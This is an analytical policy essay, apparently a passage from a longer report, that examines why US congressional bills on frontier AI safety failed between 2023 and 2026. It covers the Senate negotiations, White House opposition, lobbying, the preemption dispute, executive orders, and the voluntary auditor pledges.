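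Chuck Schumer (D-N.Y.), then the majority leader, did much of the Senate's work on AI in 2023 in private meetings. His working group published a roadmap in May 2024 that left the committees to write the bills. Hickok and Rotenberg, who objected to the closed meetings at the time, call them a consequential mistake in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026). But secrecy is a weak explanation for why no law passed, since Blumenthal and Hawley held public hearings in 2023 and didn't get one passed either.

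Time is a better explanation for some of the four bills than for others.

| Bill | Introduced | Days left in that Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Romney bill | 19 December 2024 | 15 |
| Risk Evaluation Act | 29 September 2025 | 461 |
| FRONTIER Act | 23 July 2026 | 164 |
| MONITOR Act | 3 December 2026 | 31 |

The Romney bill failed in 2024 because it had only 15 days over Christmas to pass both chambers, which is too little time for any major bill. Nobody tried again, although Romney's four cosponsors stayed in the Senate after he retired and could have reintroduced the same text in January 2025. They may have thought it hopeless under a new president who had just revoked his predecessor's AI order, but this is a guess.

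The Risk Evaluation Act had well over a year to advance. In December 2025, the only action on the U.S. Senate bill's record was its introduction, and it was still pending in the Commerce Committee when Senator Blackburn joined as a cosponsor in March 2026. Senator Cruz, who chairs the committee, took a different approach from Senator Hawley. His own main AI bill, the SANDBOX Act of September 2025, would let companies apply for waivers from federal rules. This difference probably kept the Risk Evaluation Act off the committee's agenda, though Cruz is not known to have said so.

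The FRONTIER Act's 164 days included the August recess and the six weeks around the election. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to delay the election break until lawmakers passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. He had already signaled that the House would not act first. The late date made the bill easy to put off, but Johnson's decision kept it off the floor in September.

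### The Senate talks

The collapse of the unpublished Senate draft is the best documented of these failures. Senators John Thune, the majority leader, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar ran the talks. Stan reported that Cruz canceled a markup planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation. On 10 September a bipartisan bill seemed perhaps a week away. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that by the next day the negotiators were again disagreeing over how far it should go. One dispute was over who would run the safety tests.

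Thune was noncommittal in public, telling reporters on 15 September that they would see "if it gets any traction". John Barrasso (R-Wyo.), the second-ranking Republican, didn't expect a solution to get a vote, and mentioned the short calendar and other priorities (Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026)). Two weeks later the talks were at a standstill, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Cruz told them he was frustrated that the two parties had no agreement, and said any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress.

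Republicans had a majority on Cruz's committee, so he could probably have sent a Republican bill to the floor without Klobuchar. It would have failed there because he needed Democratic votes to reach 60.

On the day the standstill became public, Mark Warner (D-Va.) tried to bypass the talks by asking for unanimous consent to pass a short bill. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have to write safety plans, give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

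Cruz objected, as he had in 2023. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), he thought the bill would give the board and the department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily.

A single objection defeats a unanimous consent request, so the episode doesn't show how many senators supported the bill. Warner said he had not spoken to any member of either party who thought Congress didn't need to act. Even if that is true, senators who agree that Congress should act can still disagree about every bill.

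### White House opposition

President Biden's administration favored some rules for frontier AI, but none of the first three proposals became law. White House opposition can therefore explain only why no bill was enacted after January 2025.

The administration was a serious obstacle from 2025 on. Its AI Action Plan, released that July, emphasized innovation and removing barriers, as FedScoop noted when Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill in September. The president also spent much of the year trying to stop the states from regulating AI.

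Trump moved toward government testing in 2026 but still did not support legislation. In mid-September, he called the issue a "hoax" on social media and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He added that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies. At the end of the month, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

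Trump never had to veto a bill, because leaders of his own party controlled the schedule in both chambers and had little reason to spend floor time on one he might reject. Overriding a veto would have taken two-thirds of both chambers. It is hard to tell how much this influenced Johnson, who gave other reasons. He said that AI companies "can self-police" and that a moratorium on development would make the country lose its edge over China. None of the bipartisan proposals then before Congress would have imposed a moratorium, so his second reason didn't apply to the FRONTIER Act.

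### Lobbying and campaign money

Federal disclosures show that OpenAI and Anthropic rapidly increased their lobbying from a low base. OpenAI spent $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Each company spent roughly $3 million in 2025. Meta, which also lobbies on many other subjects, spent more than $24 million in 2024.

The campaign money is much larger. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It opposes strict AI rules, favors a single national standard, and said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.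 Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation helps lead the group. Neither figure is a full account of what its side spent on the 2026 elections.

This money did not win the industry the preemption law it wanted, which Congress rejected twice in 2025, once by 99 votes to 1. That casts doubt on the idea that money decided the fate of the other bills, although donors may find it easier to stop a bill than to pass one. Passing a bill takes a majority in the House, 60 senators and the president, but one committee chair or a few nervous members can be enough to stop it.

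The companies were not united against legislation either. Several of their chief executives called for regulation in September 2026 (PBS News, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026), and OpenAI was the most supportive of the Senate Commerce talks, according to Gold and Wu's *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026). The industry may still have helped block bills, since a company can call for regulation in public while resisting a particular bill in private.

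The clearest case of industry influence concerns an executive order on AI testing, which Trump planned to sign on 21 May 2026 but postponed at the last moment, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly did so after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model, and some in the industry had pushed for 14. The order he signed in June gives it 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). No comparable case is on record for any of the nine proposals.

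### Doubts about the danger

*Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) reports that members were divided even within their own parties. Johnson said in September that warnings about AI wiping out humanity were overstated. Other Republicans disagreed with him and with Trump. Thom Tillis (R-N.C.) rejected the word "hoax", and Hawley argued in the Washington Post for mandatory national security testing before release.

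The senators who took the danger seriously disagreed mainly about the remedy. Tillis wanted the industry to write its own standards first and Congress to turn some of them into law later. Warner wanted a government board to set the standards, and Cruz wanted judges involved. Disbelief therefore probably mattered more in the House, where a doubtful speaker controlled the floor, than in the Senate, where the people who might have written a law couldn't agree on one.

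Voters were not clearly concerned about frontier safety. In exit polls cited by Hickok and Rotenberg, more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. But the question combined the two subjects, and voters angry about their electricity bills may have had no view on model testing. In late September, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the election was a weak one on electricity costs (News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026)).

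### Committees

AI falls under several committees. The 2023 outline came from a Judiciary subcommittee, while the Commerce Committee oversees the department that most of the later bills would put in charge. In the House, the FRONTIER Act went to two committees, while only the Science Committee voted on Obernolte's narrower bill on CAISI.

There is little evidence that committees fought each other over these bills, although either chair can hold up a bill that needs two committees. The best documented division was within Senate Commerce. Maria Cantwell (D-Wash.), the committee's senior Democrat, took no part in the September talks between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar, although she had given feedback earlier. She opposed a light-touch approach, and she also opposed preemption if the federal standard was weak. An agreement without her could still have split her party.

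In September, Ben Ray Luján (D-N.M.) called for a select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). His proposal is evidence that members see coordination as a problem, but not that a dispute over jurisdiction prevented any of the bills from passing.

### The price of a bipartisan bill

Preemption slowed the House effort. According to Bullock, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to join an AI bill that overrode state laws before Trahan agreed. Bullock also thinks that most AI safety advocates, and several other groups opposed to the June draft, would have supported it or stayed neutral if it had clearly overridden only the state laws it replaced with federal rules. The July bill came much closer to doing that, but by then the House was about to leave for its August recess.

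Linking two issues can block a law even when most members want some version of it. In a hypothetical Senate, 40 members would vote for safety rules only with preemption, 35 only without it, 15 either way and 10 not at all. Ninety senators want safety rules, but a bill with preemption would get 55 votes and a bill without it would get 50, so neither would reach the 60 needed to end a filibuster.

The real numbers are unknown, but Cruz and Cantwell hold roughly these opposing positions. The Risk Evaluation Act avoided the dispute by leaving state laws in place, but it therefore offered nothing to the Republicans who cared most about preemption.

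### A law that did pass

Congress can pass AI legislation, and did so in 2025 with the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated fakes, without their consent, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Senators Cruz and Klobuchar sponsored the bill, which the Senate passed by unanimous consent in December 2024, but the House ran out of time. They reintroduced it in January 2025, the Senate passed it again the next month, and the House then passed it by 409 votes to 2. Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

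The second attempt took about four months, less time than the FRONTIER Act had. The president and lead senators were the same, so it is hard to blame the frontier bills' failure on Congress being unable to legislate on technology.

Several things made the Take It Down Act easier to pass. Victims, some of them schoolgirls, could describe what had happened to them. The first lady campaigned for the bill. Large technology companies, including Meta and Google, supported it because it required them to take down content that few of them wanted to defend. The Federal Trade Commission could enforce the removal rule, so Congress didn't need to create a new agency. The bill also let states keep their own laws against intimate images shared without consent. Civil liberties groups warned that people would abuse the removal process to censor lawful speech, but no senator was willing to object on the floor.

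A frontier bill is harder for legislators to pass because its worst harms haven't happened yet, its duties fall on developers, and its sponsors have to decide which officials to trust with a new power. One comparison isn't enough to show which of these differences mattered most. The July 2026 incident did have a real victim, Hugging Face, but a hacked company gets less sympathy than a hospital would.

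### Commitments and orders before 2026

Presidents secured some safeguards without Congress. In July 2023 leading AI companies agreed with the Biden administration to test their most powerful models for biological, cyber and other risks. The companies intended these commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). No such federal law followed, so by their own terms the commitments should still apply.

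The October 2023 executive order went further. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make developers report to the Commerce Department when they used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. They had to describe how they protected the model's weights and share the results of their safety tests. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) summarizes the order's wider aims. In September 2024 the department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it never finished that rule. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

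The repeal of the executive order is a rough test of whether executive action takes pressure off Congress. If the order had been reducing demand for a statute, its repeal would likely have led to more bills. In the following 14 months, the Risk Evaluation Act was the only new bill among the nine broad proposals, and Republican leaders put more effort into stopping states from regulating AI. The test is imperfect because the election that led to the repeal also brought in a government hostile to regulation, but it suggests that removing a federal rule doesn't by itself persuade Congress to write one.

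### What Mythos changed

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit serious software flaws by itself and on a large scale. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had similar abilities. The two models changed how involved the administration thought it needed to be in frontier AI, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*.

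Mythos also affected Congress. Bullock reports that Trahan wrote that the model's cyber capabilities led her to support the Great American AI Act, one of the few cases where a sponsor has publicly linked a decision to a particular model. Members published four of the nine broad proposals in the 31 months before April 2026 and the other five in the next eight months.

Mythos did not prompt all five texts. Obernolte had already been working on his bill for months, so Mythos did more to help him find a partner than to give him the idea. The sponsors of the later texts also had the July incident and the industry's own September warnings to consider.

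The administration's main response was an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities and design a voluntary program around it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Participating developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

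The tests cover only cyber abilities, so a model that could design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

Ten days after signing the June order, the administration barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a Mythos-class model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether. The administration used export control powers, which the order's disclaimer did not limit. A company could therefore decline a voluntary review, and the government could still take its model off the market. Bullock calls this a de facto licensing regime and thinks it made a statute urgent, because the company got no due process and the government relied on powers Congress wrote for other purposes.

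### Auditors by 31 December

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary program's framework in early August and chose not to publish it (Center for American Progress), which made it harder for Congress to build on. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups argued that lawmakers needed to see the framework to turn its safeguards into law.

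On 29 September, the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Trump hosted technology executives at the White House. The two sides signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. It says that turning its steps into law may make sense "over time". Trump then created the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, a task force to deal with the companies (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it.

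The September accord had no dates. In early December the SI Force and the six companies that had signed (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on some, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls.
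- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The pledges are voluntary, so the SI Force can't penalize a company that misses a date. The accord also sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Alder could hire a firm on 30 December, give it very little to do, and still meet its pledge.

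The pledges are faster. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a verifier's first report might not have come until late 2029, even with a fairly prompt start. But unlike that verifier, the SI Force's auditors have no license that can be revoked, no legal right to see records and no legal duty to report to the government.

The orders and pledges gave Republican leaders a reason to wait, but for some of the senators already pressing for a law, they were a reason to go further. After the September meeting, Johnson praised the industry's statement of principles and its promise of internal and external review but did not commit to any bill. Hawley was glad that the administration was doing some testing informally and wanted a law to "firm it up". Brian Schatz (D-Hawaii), a cosponsor of Warner's bill, doubted that companies preparing for enormous stock offerings would put safety ahead of their shareholders.

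In the short run, the voluntary pledges did more to delay a bill than to help one, because the leaders who could wait also controlled the schedule. The pledges may help a bill later, since a company that already pays for an outside auditor can't easily argue that a law requiring one would ruin it. The revocation of the 2023 executive order is also a good argument for a statute, because a new president can end a voluntary program on the first day.

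### The next Congress

Democrats will take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). This removes one documented obstacle, because Johnson and Cruz will no longer decide which bills get a vote in the House or a markup in Senate Commerce.

AI has become an issue in the contest for Senate majority leader. On 19 November, John Hickenlooper (D-Colo.) wrote to both candidates, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen (D-Md.), asking them to have an AI plan ready on the first day. He called for third-party evaluation and for considering a ban on recursive self-improvement (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Van Hollen answered with a plan to require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and make developers liable, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026).

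Winning enough votes would still be difficult. Hickenlooper put the Democrats' likely strength at up to 56 seats, so a bill would need at least four Republicans to reach 60. Hawley and Jerry Moran, who have both sponsored frontier AI bills, are the obvious first two. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including at least 11 Republicans. Trump's position will therefore matter as much as it did before the election, unless the sponsors can attach their text to a bill he would be unwilling to veto.

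Some Democrats also want new committees, with Hickenlooper suggesting a Senate select committee and Van Hollen a joint committee of both chambers. Either could build expertise and keep attention on AI. But if the new committee couldn't send bills to the floor, the existing committees would still have to approve everything, and members might use its inquiries as a reason to wait. Setting up a committee also takes time, and Senate Democrats were debating in November how to move quickly (Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026)).

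The revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act would all give the Commerce Department new powers over AI companies. This is awkward for Democrats because Hakeem Jeffries (D-N.Y.), who is due to become speaker, promised in November to investigate what he called a "corrupt abuse of power" by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the department, in a dispute over Nvidia. Democrats could accept Lutnick as the first official to use the new powers, delay them until after the 2028 election, or give them to a more independent body. Cruz had also objected to giving the department too much authority, so choosing another body might win some Republican votes.

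Because of the SI Force's deadlines, the new majority's committees can use the end of January as a checkpoint. By then, those with subpoena power can ask each of the six companies whom it hired, what the auditor may see, and whether the board committee has met. If the answers are poor, the sponsors will have a much better case for a statute than they had in September. If the answers are good, Congress could write the same duties into law at little cost to the companies that already meet them, and extend them to developers that never signed.
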